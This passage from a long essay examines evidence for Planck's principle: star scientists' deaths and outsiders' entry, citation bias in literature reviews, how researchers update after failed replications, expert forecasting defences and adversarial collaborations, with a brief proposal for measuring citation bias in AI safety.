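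Si and Wang (2026) extend the work on coauthors in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*. They analysed 63 life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1995 and 2008, and their 9,263 pairings with coauthors. They measured the distance between two researchers' expertise as the average distance between the journals they published in, counting journals as close if they cite much the same literature. After a death, coauthors produced significantly less high-quality work only if their expertise was close to the dead scientist's. The number of papers fell less among coauthors at intermediate distances than among the closest and most distant ones.

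The result for quality supports the view that close colleagues depend on a star for ideas, while the result for quantity suggests that distant colleagues depend on a star for skills they lack. Si and Wang did not test whether outsiders enter the field, so their study extends the finding about coauthors but does not replicate the finding about outsiders, which is the most relevant to Planck's principle.

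*Death of the Salesman, But Not the Sales Force* (Azoulay, Wahlen and Zuckerman Sivan, 2018) compared citations to papers by 720 elite life scientists who died prematurely with citations to equivalent papers by scientists who were still alive. After a scientist's death, citations to their papers rose relative to the others and stayed higher for up to ten years, even though the scientist could no longer promote the work at conferences and in later papers.

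The increase in citations was largest for papers that had attracted little attention before, and for stars who died relatively young. It was also larger for the scientists whom colleagues commemorated most. The researchers therefore attribute it mainly to friends and colleagues who drew attention to the dead scientist's work. A paper's quality does not change when its author dies, so they treat the extra citations as a sign that how scientists value a paper depends partly on how it is promoted.

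This is compatible with the arrival of outsiders. Azoulay and colleagues found that after a star's death, the number of papers by non-collaborators that didn't cite the star rose by about 16%, while the number that did cite the star rose by about 8%. (These figures come from separate regressions, so they do not average out to the overall 8.6%.) A subfield can honour its former leader while taking up new approaches. Citing someone doesn't imply agreement, and a citation in a memorial spirit may involve no judgement about the claim. But the data show no sign that scientists abandon a star's work once the star can no longer defend it.

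### How far this supports Planck

Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders' papers in a field rose by about 11% when a star died before the age of 61. When the star was 61 or older, the estimate was 1%, with a confidence interval from about −7% to 9%. The gap between the two groups could be due to chance, but nothing here suggests that the deaths of the oldest stars open up their fields the most. We would expect that pattern if the main obstacle were the ageing opponents Planck imagined, who would never accept a new truth. Perhaps the influence of older stars had already begun to fade, or their successors were already in place.

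The entrants may not have been challenging established views, either. The researchers measured this with a variant of the disruption index that excludes later papers citing a paper's references but not the paper itself. Scores run from −1, for papers that built on earlier work, to 1, for papers that displaced it. After a star's death, the increase in outsiders' papers was almost entirely in the middle of this range. The researchers describe this as many small revolutions, in which new ideas become prominent "without necessarily eclipsing prior approaches".

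Larrègue and Gingras's objection that the disruption index reflects referencing habits more than innovation also applies here. If they are right, the index can't show whether the entrants overturned existing views or left them intact. That leaves the study with no direct evidence that outsiders contradicted the stars they followed.

The results also don't show that science as a whole gained. The entrants did not publish more in total, so their new papers replaced work they would otherwise have done elsewhere, and the study doesn't measure the value of that work. Leaders who set a field's agenda may also be useful while it is young, because shared methods let people build on each other's results. The prospect of controlling an agenda might also encourage scientists to take risks early in their careers. Today's entrants may themselves hold back later newcomers, since some of them become eminent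 too. Papers by scientists who later joined the National Academies or became Howard Hughes investigators rose by about 23% after a star's death.

Azoulay and colleagues became more cautious in their conclusions over time. They opened the abstract of a July 2015 draft by answering the question in their title with "Sort of." In the abstract of their December 2015 working paper, they concluded that star scientists hold on to their position "a bit too long." In the published version, they say that the results lend credence to Planck's remark, but they call the implications for social welfare ambiguous and decline to draw policy conclusions.

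They also warn against applying the findings outside the life sciences, where researchers cluster in small, fairly independent subfields. In parts of physics, whoever controls access to expensive equipment may favour insiders as successors. In fields where people mostly work alone, newcomers may face fewer obstacles to begin with. It is also unclear whether the findings apply to industrial research, because market signals help determine which approaches people pursue there. The same uncertainty applies to AI safety, where companies do much of the work.

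The study's most important limit is that it measures who publishes, not what anyone believes. Nobody read the papers to see whether their authors accepted or rejected a star's claims, and most of the subfields may never have contained a dispute. Some readers have still treated the result as evidence of resistance to ideas. *The Social Abduction of Science* (2021) cites it as a sign that "conservative forces" hold back hypotheses that outsiders might have offered, and says that this resistance sometimes ends only with death. The data show that outsiders' papers became more common, but not that anyone had resisted the ideas in them.

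The entrants may have held the same opinions for years before they published in the subfield. In that case, a death would change the balance of published opinion without changing anyone's beliefs. Geologists may similarly have accepted in private that continents move before they felt safe writing about it. The remaining insiders may also have changed their minds after learning from the entrants, in which case conversion would have followed replacement. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to identify a disputed claim in each subfield and record what the same scientists wrote about it before and after the star's death.

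## Do literature reviews confirm what their authors already believe?

Most newcomers learn a field's findings from reviews long before they have read many of the original studies. If senior researchers write those reviews and favour evidence for their own positions, newcomers may pick up the old view without having a stake in it. Replacing senior researchers with newcomers would then change a field less than Planck expected.

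Researchers usually test for this by measuring citation bias, the tendency to cite studies more often because their results support a claim, regardless of their quality. They have found it many times, mostly in medicine. They have had more trouble showing that authors' existing beliefs cause it, because people with no opinion to defend also cite studies that found the effect being tested more often than studies that didn't.

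### How a prior view gets into a review

A prior view can affect the first step of a literature review, finding the studies, without the reviewer noticing. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop gives an example from her own work in *The psychology of experimental psychologists* (2020). In talks, she used to cite three twin studies that pointed to a strong genetic component in children's language disorders. A study published in 2005 found something very different, and she left it out for a year or two, even though she had collaborated with its authors and knew the result well. She noticed the omission only when she checked the literature to write a review. She then looked for a reason this study differed from the others and found a plausible one.

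Reviewers can be just as selective when the evidence is easy to find. For *Citation bias* (2021), the Danish physician Peter Gøtzsche and a colleague examined 38 reviews that recommended physical methods of controlling house dust mites to help people with asthma. They compared each review's reference list with the trials published at least two years before it. Twenty-seven reviews cited a disproportionate share of favourable trials, and only one cited a disproportionate share of unfavourable ones. The most frequently cited trial had seven patients per group. Gøtzsche had already concluded that the methods don't work, but anyone can repeat the count.

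Grading studies gives a reviewer more freedom, because most studies have flaws and the reviewer has to decide how much each flaw matters. Later authors may then copy the reviewer's summary without checking it. In *Unintended Consequences*, Leng and Leng describe a five-sentence letter from 1980, which reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients given narcotics. By 2017, 608 papers had cited it. Of these, 439 used it as evidence that addiction is rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 didn't mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital.

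### Cholesterol, diet and heart disease

One of the first measurements of citation bias was Uffe Ravnskov's *Cholesterol lowering trials in coronary heart disease* (1992), which compared the results of 22 controlled trials with how often other scientists had cited them. Trials that their own directors regarded as supportive received almost six times as many citations as the rest. Journal prestige doesn't explain the gap, because even among trials in major journals, the supportive ones averaged 61 citations a year and the unsupportive ones eight, according to Leng and Leng.

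Ravnskov then concluded that lowering cholesterol does not reduce mortality and is unlikely to prevent heart disease. Within a few years, large trials of cholesterol-lowering drugs called statins had shown that it does both. He was right that people were neglecting contrary trials, but wrong about the effects of lowering cholesterol. Citation bias is a good reason to go back to the neglected studies, but it doesn't show what those studies found overall or what later ones will find.

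Leng (2018), in *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*, studied a narrower question from the same controversy, which was whether people who already have heart disease benefit from changing the fats in their diet. Four randomised trials, published between 1965 and 1968, were the only ones with full results until 1984. Only the Oslo trial supported the diet. The case is unusually clean because every reviewer had the same four trials to cite for more than 15 years. Leng classified 62 reviews by what their authors concluded from the trial evidence.

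| Reviewers' verdict on the diet | Reviews | Share citing the Oslo trial | Citations to the other three trials, as a share of those possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 28 | 100% | 11% |
| Neutral | 17 | 100% | 57% |
| Unsupportive | 17 | 71% | 51% |

Of the 28 supportive reviews, 23 cited the Oslo trial and none of the others. The sceptics were more even-handed, but five of their 17 reviews cited only trials that supported their view. Both groups cited the Oslo trial more readily than the others, perhaps because it was the only one with statistically significant results.

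These figures don't show whether the reviewers formed their opinions before or after choosing which trials to cite. A reviewer who already favoured the diet might have left out the other three trials, but one whose search had found only the Oslo trial would reasonably have concluded that the evidence was favourable. Showing the second reviewer the missing trials might have changed their opinion. Leng raises both possibilities but can't distinguish them, because he inferred each reviewer's opinion from the same review whose references he was counting.

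### How one claim became a fact

Many specialists believed that β-amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. To trace this belief through the literature, the neurologist Steven Greenberg collected all 242 English-language PubMed papers that discussed it, along with the 675 citations in those discussions (*How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, 2009).

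Ten early papers contained most of the relevant experimental data. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to this group, or about 50 each. The six critical papers received about two each, although nobody published a rebuttal of their findings.

Much of this happened through reviews. Greenberg counted citation paths, the chains in which one paper cites a second, which cites a third, and so on. Of the paths supporting the claim, 95% ran through four reviews by a single research group, compared with 8% for four papers chosen at random. The wording of the claim also became more certain as papers repeated it. One author stated as fact that β-amyloid deposits come before other damage to the muscle, citing a paper whose authors had written only that they "may represent early changes". Greenberg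 also obtained nine funded grant proposals and found similar distortions in eight.

Loyalty to a laboratory can't explain the pattern, since two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four famous ones. Its members never cited one of those two again, although they cited other primary data on β-amyloid 104 times. They seem to have been protecting a claim they had invested in, but Greenberg also suggests that there is often little more to say about an effect that failed to appear, so even the researchers who reported its absence move on. Once the critical papers had dropped out of the reviews, authors who relied on reviews would never have come across them. He calls this an information cascade, in which people repeat the prevailing view because others hold it. A few committed researchers can start a cascade, and many others with no commitment to the claim can then continue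 it.

### Do authors favour positive results or their own side?

*Scientific citations favor positive results* (Duyx, Urlings and colleagues, 2017) provides the broadest estimate of citation bias, pooling 52 studies. Articles with statistically significant results received 1.6 times as many citations as those without (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.8). Articles whose authors explicitly concluded that they had supported their hypothesis received 2.7 times as many (2.0 to 3.7). The evidence was strongest in biomedicine and weakest in the natural sciences. Of the 52 studies, 29 found the bias, 12 had mixed results and 11 did not find it.

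A preference for positive results isn't the same as a preference for one's own side. A simple model separates them:

log odds(paper *i* cites study *j*) = α + β·Positive*ⱼ* + γ·Agree*ᵢⱼ* + controls

Positive is 1 if study *j* found an effect, and Agree is 1 if its result matches the position of the person writing paper *i*. If everyone prefers positive results, β is above zero. If people prefer results that match their own position, γ is above zero, and only γ measures confirmation. β and γ can't be estimated separately when all the authors hold the same view, because the positive results are then also the ones that match their view. This was nearly the case in Greenberg's network.

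Urlings, Duyx and colleagues (2019), in *Selective citation in scientific literature*, estimated both effects separately for 169 publications on whether bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, harms human health. Positive studies were about 1.5 times as likely to be cited as negative ones. Agreement between the citing and cited papers made almost no difference, with an odds ratio of 1.06 and a confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.42. Self-citation and author prominence had far larger effects. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* also reports that agreement had little effect in research on childhood asthma.

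Research on dietary salt shows the opposite pattern. In *Why do we think we know what we know?*, Trinquart, Johns and Galea (2016) classified 269 reports on whether populations would benefit from eating less salt. Supportive and contradictory reports received similar numbers of citations overall, but the odds that one report cited another were 1.51 times as high if both had reached the same conclusion. Researchers on the two sides also rarely wrote papers together. Perhaps confirmation appears mainly in fields split into sizeable camps. In the bisphenol A literature, by contrast, authors who concluded that there was harm outnumbered those who concluded there was none by 92 to 28.

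In a reply, Neal (2016) argued that the evidence strongly favours eating less salt, so the polarised citations shouldn't lead anyone to treat the two sides as equally reasonable. He had a stake as chair of the Australian division of a campaign against salt, but the logic is sound. If one side in a dispute is right, its members will cite mostly supporting studies because most good studies support them, and a network analysis that ignores study quality will count this as bias.

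Research quality has explained little of the tendency to cite positive results. Gøtzsche found in 1987 that reports of arthritis drug trials disproportionately cited positive earlier trials in 44 cases and negative ones in 22, and better methods did not account for the difference. Duyx and colleagues also found no relation between research quality and citations.

Reviewers' preference for recent trials can outweigh any preference for supportive ones. Gøtzsche describes a 1995 study of eight reviews of pneumococcal vaccines that found unsupportive trials were twice as likely to be cited as supportive ones. All seven adult trials published before 1980 were supportive, and six of the seven published later were not, so the reviewers may simply have preferred newer work.

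Visibility is harder to allow for. In one set of 458 articles, those with significant results were cited twice as often, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for the journal's prominence. Gøtzsche objects that this adjustment may remove a real effect. If a leading journal accepts a paper because its result is significant, and the paper is cited more because it appeared there, then the significant result still led to the extra citations. He is right that the literature ends up distorted either way. But the cause matters for the question of committed positions, because an author who cites whatever appears in the best-known journals isn't defending a position.

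Reviewers' conclusions are most strongly associated with their financial ties. In *Why review articles on the health-effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) analysed 106 reviews, 39 of which concluded that passive smoking is not harmful. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 29 of those 39. After adjusting for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, the odds of finding no harm were 88 times as high for authors with such ties. The confidence interval runs from 16 to 477, so there is clearly an association, but its size is very uncertain. The industry may have paid people to reach this conclusion or sought out people who had already reached it, and the data fit both explanations.

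### Judging and analysing studies

Experimenters can test more directly whether beliefs affect judgment by changing a study's results while keeping its methods the same. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, asked 75 journal reviewers to referee manuscripts that described the same procedure with different results. Reviewers favoured the manuscripts that agreed with their presumed viewpoint. According to the textbook chapter *Can you trust the published literature?*, they criticised the methods when the findings were negative and accepted the same methods when the findings were positive.

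In this experiment, though, the result that agreed with the reviewers' views was also the positive one, so a general preference for positive results could account for some of what Mahoney attributed to those views. The European Association of Science Editors summarises a later trial of this preference in *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010). Emerson and colleagues sent 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a paper, which differed only in whether the treatment had made a difference. Reviewers who got the positive version were more likely to recommend publication, gave the identical methods higher scores and found fewer errors.

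For *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993), Jonathan Koehler surveyed scientists on opposite sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception. They rated research reports more highly when the results agreed with what they already believed. The effect was larger for general judgements, such as the overall quality of the methods, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. In a separate experiment with graduate students, the effect was larger among those with stronger beliefs.

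Koehler also pointed out that this behaviour may be defensible, because a surprising result is itself some evidence that a study went wrong. Suppose a reviewer has 90% credence in a claim and thinks that half of all studies are sound. Suppose also that sound studies give the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 50% of the time. The reviewer should then put the chance that a study is sound at about 62% if it supports the claim and about 26% if it contradicts the claim, so it is correct to mark down the contrary study.

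On these assumptions, the contrary result should still lower the same reviewer's credence from 90% to 79%, because its likelihood ratio is 0.3:0.7. If they instead label the study as poor and leave it out, they stay at 90%. In a published review this also misleads readers, who see a low quality score and can't tell that it rests partly on the reviewer's opinion of the conclusion.

Prior views may also affect the studies themselves. In a project led by Nate Breznau, more than 70 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Their estimates of the effect ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive. Breznau and his colleagues reported in 2022 that the researchers' attitudes and expertise explained very little of this variation. George Borjas and Breznau reanalysed the experiment in *Ideological Bias in the Production of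 Research Findings* (2024), using 71 teams whose members had stated their views on immigration policy before they began. Teams that favoured immigration tended to estimate more positive effects, and teams that opposed it more negative ones. Participants also rated other teams' research designs, and gave lower scores to those from teams with strong views in either direction.

The two analyses are compatible, because attitudes can shift the average result while explaining little of the total variation in results. The researchers' attitudes were not randomly assigned, so teams with different politics may also have differed in training or preferred methods. If the association is causal, even a fair reviewer will reproduce some of the bias, because it is already in the estimates they review.

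### How far systematic methods help

In a systematic review, reviewers set out their question, search terms and rules for including studies in advance, then report what they found at each step. This makes it harder for them to forget a study that doesn't fit their view, as Bishop did, and easier for a critic to spot one that is missing. Many reviewers also combine the studies' results statistically in a meta-analysis.

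People dismiss small pieces of evidence one at a time even when they aren't biased, and pooling the evidence addresses this. Gøtzsche gives the example of streptokinase, a heart attack drug. A later meta-analysis showed that eight trials with 2,432 patients had established by 1973 that it reduced deaths. By 1988, researchers had run 25 more trials with 34,542 patients, and the estimate barely changed. Many of those patients got no streptokinase. Poor use of earlier work is common in medicine. According to Leng and Leng, reports of clinical trials cite only about a quarter of the relevant earlier trials, and typically just two, however many there are.

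Systematic methods don't remove judgement. In the salt dispute, ten systematic reviews drew on a total of 48 studies, yet if one review included a study, the chance that another did too was only 27%. Supportive reviews included 44% of the supportive studies on average, against 23% for the other reviews, and contradictory reviews likewise included a larger share of the contradictory studies than other reviews did. Trinquart and colleagues could not establish that the reviewers chose studies to suit their own views, because different rules about which patients or study designs to include would also have led to different conclusions.

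The search can also let bias back in. *Citation bias in otolaryngology systematic reviews* (Vassar, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) found that in 72% of 539 systematic reviews, the reviewers had looked for extra studies in the reference lists of studies they had already found. Any citation bias in those lists then carries over. Database searches have a different weakness. *The strong focus on positive results in abstracts* (Duyx, Swaen and colleagues, 2019) points out that they usually cover only titles, abstracts and keywords, where researchers tend to put their positive findings. Journal searches also miss unpublished results. About half of the antidepressant trials in US regulators' records had negative results, and only about half of those were published.

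A systematic review by Duyx and colleagues missed the 1987 study that was probably the first to demonstrate citation bias in a review of medical trials. Gøtzsche, who wrote the 1987 study, later found it using one of the review's search terms. The reviewers had no apparent reason to leave it out.

Language models could make thorough searches take much less work, but they may also spread existing biases. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025), Andres Algaba and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded, suggest references for 10,000 papers. It produced about 275,000, and those that matched real papers tended to be highly cited already. A model can pass on citation bias in this way without having an opinion on the topic. If asked about β-amyloid in muscle disease, a system with this bias would probably list the four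 papers with about 50 citations each and leave out the six with about two. Newer systems usually search the literature before they answer, which should help unless the search ranks papers by citations.

The summary can contain errors too. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Models often turned a finding about the people in a study into a claim about people in general, and were nearly five times as likely as human summarisers to generalise too broadly. Neither study tested whether reviews confirm the user's opinion. Researchers could test this by requesting the same review many times, varying only the opinion stated in the request, and counting how often each study appears.

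### Measuring citation bias in AI safety

These findings may not apply to AI safety, whose literature is younger and appears largely outside journals. Greenberg's method would still work there. The first step would be to choose a narrow claim with experimental evidence both for and against it, such as the claim that a language model's written reasoning reveals how it reached its answer. A broad claim, such as that alignment is hard, would not work because people disagree about which experiments bear on it.

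The next step would be to collect everything that cites those experiments, including company reports and forum posts, where a citation is often just a link. Coders who don't know who ran each experiment would rate its methods, preferably before seeing the result, and classify the result. They would also need to use earlier writing or surveys to establish what each citing author thought before the experiment appeared. Otherwise the study would have the same problem as Leng's, where a reviewer's opinion might have come from the evidence they happened to find.

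The model above could then separate citations made because a result confirms the reviewer's view from those made because it is striking. An experiment in which an AI system deceives its developers is dramatic and also supports the pessimists' view, so they might cite it for either reason. If optimists also cite such experiments more than reassuring ones of equal quality, drama is probably part of the reason. If each camp mainly cites the results that suit it, that suggests confirmation bias. Estimating γ separately for each camp would test both for stubbornness in the same way.

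Gøtzsche counted a trial as available to an author two years after publication, but in AI safety an experiment may by then concern models that nobody uses, so a gap of a few months would be more sensible. It would also help to follow the same authors for several years. Established researchers who began to cite contrary experiments would at least be taking notice of them, which they must do before changing their minds. If newcomers' reference lists closely matched their supervisors', that would suggest they were inheriting one camp's selection of the evidence.

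## How far do scientists move when a result contradicts them?

Citations record what authors choose to write, so they show only indirectly what authors believe. Measuring beliefs directly means asking the same people the same question before and after a result arrives. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) did this with 1,096 psychologists, all graduate students or more senior.

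### Beliefs before and after a replication

Each psychologist read summaries of up to three published experiments. One had found that Americans expect a rich person to live further north in an imaginary city than a poor person, while people in Hong Kong expect the opposite. Participants estimated the size of each effect and how probable they thought it was that the effect was more than trivial, meaning larger than a tenth of a standard deviation. Large groups of laboratories had agreed to repeat the experiments, but their results were not yet public. Between 12 and 18 months later, the participants read those results and answered again.

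To work out how far each person should have moved, McDiarmid turned their first answers into a bell curve and combined it with the replication result. Each counts in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by its variance:

revised estimate = (prior estimate × prior precision + replication estimate × replication precision) / (prior precision + replication precision)

Someone might estimate an effect at 0.25 and be 85% confident that it exceeds 0.1. If a replication then finds an effect of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05, they should give that result about eight times as much weight as their prior. Their estimate should fall to 0.07, and their confidence that the effect exceeds 0.1 should fall to 27%.

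| Direction the replication called for | Average credence before | Average credence after | Bayesian standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| Up | 68% | 80% | 97% |

The psychologists made about 60% of the warranted change when they should have become less confident, and about 40% when they should have become more confident. A 35-point fall in confidence is a large change of mind, and it didn't depend on researchers retiring.

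The Bayesian standard is demanding because it assumes that people fully trust the replication and think it tests the same effect as the original. Someone who suspects that clicking on a screen differs from marking a paper map has reason to move less. But even participants who gave the replication the best possible ratings for quality and similarity moved less than the standard required, ending at 17% rather than 4%. Reasonable doubt probably explains only part of the shortfall.

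Personal investment did little to stop participants from changing their beliefs. They had rated how much they wanted each finding to be upheld on a five-point scale, and those who wanted it most lowered their credence more than others did, largely because they had started higher. Among people with the same starting credence, each step up the scale was associated with a final credence about two points higher, a difference barely distinguishable from zero. McDiarmid also had one group judge the replication methods before they knew the results. Confident believers in an effect did not become clearly more critical of the methods once the results contradicted their belief, unlike the scientists in Koehler's study of extrasensory perception.

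However, the participants had little at stake. Nearly all of them were presumably judging other people's experiments, and even those who wanted a finding to hold up had less to lose than someone who had built a laboratory on it. Some may also have guessed the study's purpose and tried to look open-minded. The result is good evidence that ordinary members of a field can change their minds, but weak evidence about the people who founded the line of research.

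Studies with other designs also found that researchers respond to evidence. *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?* (van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues, 2023) found that psychologists' belief in a theory rose with the number of significant results in hypothetical cases. *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* covers teams that analysed the same data on religion and well-being. Afterwards, 45% found the hypothesis more plausible, 10% less plausible and 45% had not changed their view, though most had already believed it and the four-point scale hides small changes.

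### Refuted claims in print

The published record changes much less than these surveys suggest. In 1993, two observational studies reported that people who took vitamin E had around 40% less heart disease. A large randomised trial called HOPE found no benefit in 2000, and later pooled analyses suggested a slightly higher risk of death. *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis, 2007) classified 165 articles that cited the 1993 studies according to their view of vitamin E.

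| Year of citing article | Favourable | Equivocal | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 77% | 21% | 2% |
| 2001 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 2005 | 50% | 16% | 34% |

Articles that cite a refuted study are a poor sample of a field, because researchers who have lost interest in the claim stop citing it. By 2006 the two studies received 20% as many citations a year as in 1997, while articles published in the same journal and year as the studies received 55% as many on average. If half of the 2006 citations were still favourable, the number of favourable citations had fallen by almost 90%. Some of that fall is because articles normally receive fewer citations as they age, but the field was dropping the claim faster than the table suggests.

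Compared with articles from 1997, the odds of a favourable view of vitamin E were about 20 times lower among later articles that cited the HOPE trial. Among later articles that didn't cite it, Tatsioni and colleagues could not distinguish the odds from those in 1997. This may mean that researchers who learned of the trial changed their minds, or that researchers who favoured vitamin E left the trial out. Such omissions seem to continue even after the scientific question is settled. A decade after trials showed that beta-carotene does not prevent cancer, ten of 16 articles citing an influential early review were still favourable. Nine of those ten left out the contrary trials, and the tenth offered a defence.

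In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) chose cases where the new evidence was especially hard to dismiss. They tracked citations of four well-known psychology findings after replications with 23 to 211 times the original number of participants found no effect. One finding was facial feedback, the claim that the position of a person's facial muscles affects how funny they find a cartoon. The share of citations that were favourable to the original study fell from 88% to 78%. For a 1998 study of ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use, the share fell from 79% to 77%, and only about a fifth of later articles mentioned the replication.

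Hardwicke and colleagues found 45 articles that gave reasons to discount a replication. Only three had a co-author from the original study, and nine had a co-author who had previously collaborated with that study's first author. Most of the others came from people with no obvious tie to the original claim, though some had presumably built on it in their own work.

Larger studies have found mixed results. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) examined 228 papers and estimated that a failed replication was associated with an average 14% fall in citations. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* examined 95 replications from a single project and found little evidence that citations adjusted to the results.

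McDiarmid showed participants the replication results, whereas researchers writing a paper have to come across them on their own. Much of the gap between the surveys and the citations may therefore arise because researchers haven't noticed the results, rather than because they resist them.

### How experts explain a failed forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 specialists in politics and economics over about two decades and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). For some events, he asked the experts in advance how likely each outcome would be if their own view of the situation were right, and how likely if a rival view were right. These answers gave the likelihood ratio each expert should use to update after the event. When Tetlock returned, those who had been wrong had changed their minds much less than their own estimates implied,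 especially the "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea.

Tetlock sorted their explanations into seven defences. The examples below are invented, and all respond to the same failed forecast, that the Soviet Communist Party would still be in power in 1993.

| Defence | Example |
|---|---|
| The conditions were not met | The forecast assumed leaders who would use force, and they didn't. |
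| An outside shock intervened | Nobody could have foreseen a botched coup. |
| It almost happened | With better plotters, the coup of August 1991 would have saved the party. |
| Only the timing was wrong | The communists will be back within ten years. |
| Politics is unpredictable | No theory could have forecast this, so the failure doesn't count against mine. |
| It was the right mistake | Overestimating the Soviet Union was safer than underestimating it. |
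| Unlikely things happen | A 20% chance of collapse is still a chance. |

Any of these defences can be true. Someone who gave an outcome 80% should expect to be wrong one time in five, and the coup might well have gone differently. But the experts used the defences in a suspiciously selective way. They often said they had nearly been right when a forecast failed, but seldom said they had nearly been wrong when one succeeded. Tetlock had promised them anonymity, so they were not simply protecting their public reputations.

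Scientists who defended vitamin E against contradictory trials said that the trials had used a synthetic form, enrolled patients whose disease was too advanced or stopped too soon. Of the 58 counterarguments that Hardwicke and colleagues catalogued, 45 appealed to differences in method or circumstances. Such a defence becomes useful when its author says what the right test would be, such as a trial in patients at an earlier stage of disease, and accepts the result.

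### When experience makes people under-react in public

A scientist might update their beliefs perfectly in private and still change their public position too slowly. The economists Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole explained how this can happen in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (1996). In their model, a manager makes a series of decisions about a project as new information arrives. Observers see the decisions but not the information, and the manager wants both to make the right decisions and to look capable.

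A simplified version shows where the incentive comes from. Two people are estimating a quantity that they initially expect to be about 0, give or take 1. Each receives a series of private readings. The able person's readings are typically off by 0.5 and the less able person's by 2. If both follow Bayes' rule honestly, their estimates typically change by these amounts:

| Reading | Able person | Less able person |
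|---|---|---|
| First | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Third | 0.18 | 0.31 |

Able people make bold first estimates because their early information is good. They have little to correct afterward, so large later revisions are a sign of poor early information. This gives anyone who wants to look able a reason to overreact at first and underreact later. Observers who understand this will allow for it, but if only one person stops, that person will look less able than they are.

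The incentive to appear consistent would produce something like Planck's principle even if no scientist were closed-minded. Age itself wouldn't matter, only how long someone has been on record about the question. A professor who takes up a new subject at 60 would again be free to react boldly to new results. The incentive should be weaker where observers soon learn who was right, because accuracy then shows ability better than consistency does.

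The model could explain why psychologists' survey answers differ from their citations, but a simpler possibility is that many authors never saw the replications. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could ask people who have published on a claim to rate anonymously how likely it is to be true, then compare their answers with what they later write.

### Adversarial collaboration

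In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree settle in advance on a test or a set of questions. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman named and promoted the method, though there were earlier examples. In 1988 Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who had reported opposite findings on whether people work harder towards goals they help to set, published joint experiments with Edwin Locke as mediator. They traced most of the conflict to how the experimenters had assigned goals. Latham's had explained the goals and encouraged people to reach them, while Erez's had stated them curtly.

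Kahneman's own attempts to resolve disagreements through joint experiments had mixed results. In 2001 he and Ralph Hertwig, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, tested whether a common error disappears when people estimate frequencies instead of probabilities. The error is to judge a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. People made the error even with a wording that Hertwig had expected to prevent it, and he and Kahneman still interpreted the results differently.

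A later dispute ended better, with Kahneman revising one of his best-known findings in his late eighties. He and Angus Deaton had reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stops rising above an income of about $75,000, but Matthew Killingsworth found in 2021 that it keeps rising. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers reanalysed the data in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023). They found that happiness levels off only among the least happy fifth or so of people, and concluded that the 2010 questions had measured unhappiness better than happiness.

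The most ambitious test so far concerns two theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory, whose leading proponent is Stanislas Dehaene, holds that we become conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts it across the brain, starting with a burst of activity called ignition. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's capacity to influence itself, and its supporters expect that network to lie mainly at the back of the brain.

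Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory and of integrated information theory helped design a test of the two theories with neutral researchers, in a group called the Cogitate Consortium. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan, and *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Neutral teams recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and, in 34 patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull.

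| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read what a person is seeing? | Predicted the front. They could read the category there, but not the identity, and the direction a face was turned only weakly by one method. | Predicted that the back would suffice. Adding the front did not improve accuracy. |
| What happens while an image stays in view? | Predicted ignition when it appears and again when it vanishes. The second burst was missing. | Predicted activity at the back for as long as the image lasted. This appeared, but only at 25 of 657 electrodes, and not for direction. |
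| Which areas synchronise? | Predicted brief links between the front and areas specialised for faces or objects. The agreed measure did not show them, but an exploratory one did. | Predicted lasting links within the back. The links were brief. |

The missing second burst is the most damaging result for workspace theory. Weak instruments are unlikely to explain it, because the same method detected such bursts in visual areas and the front of the brain responded strongly when images appeared. The most damaging result for integrated information theory is the lack of lasting synchronisation. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that this could be due to limited electrode coverage, because only 12 electrodes were in the relevant early visual areas, compared with 472 at the front of the brain.

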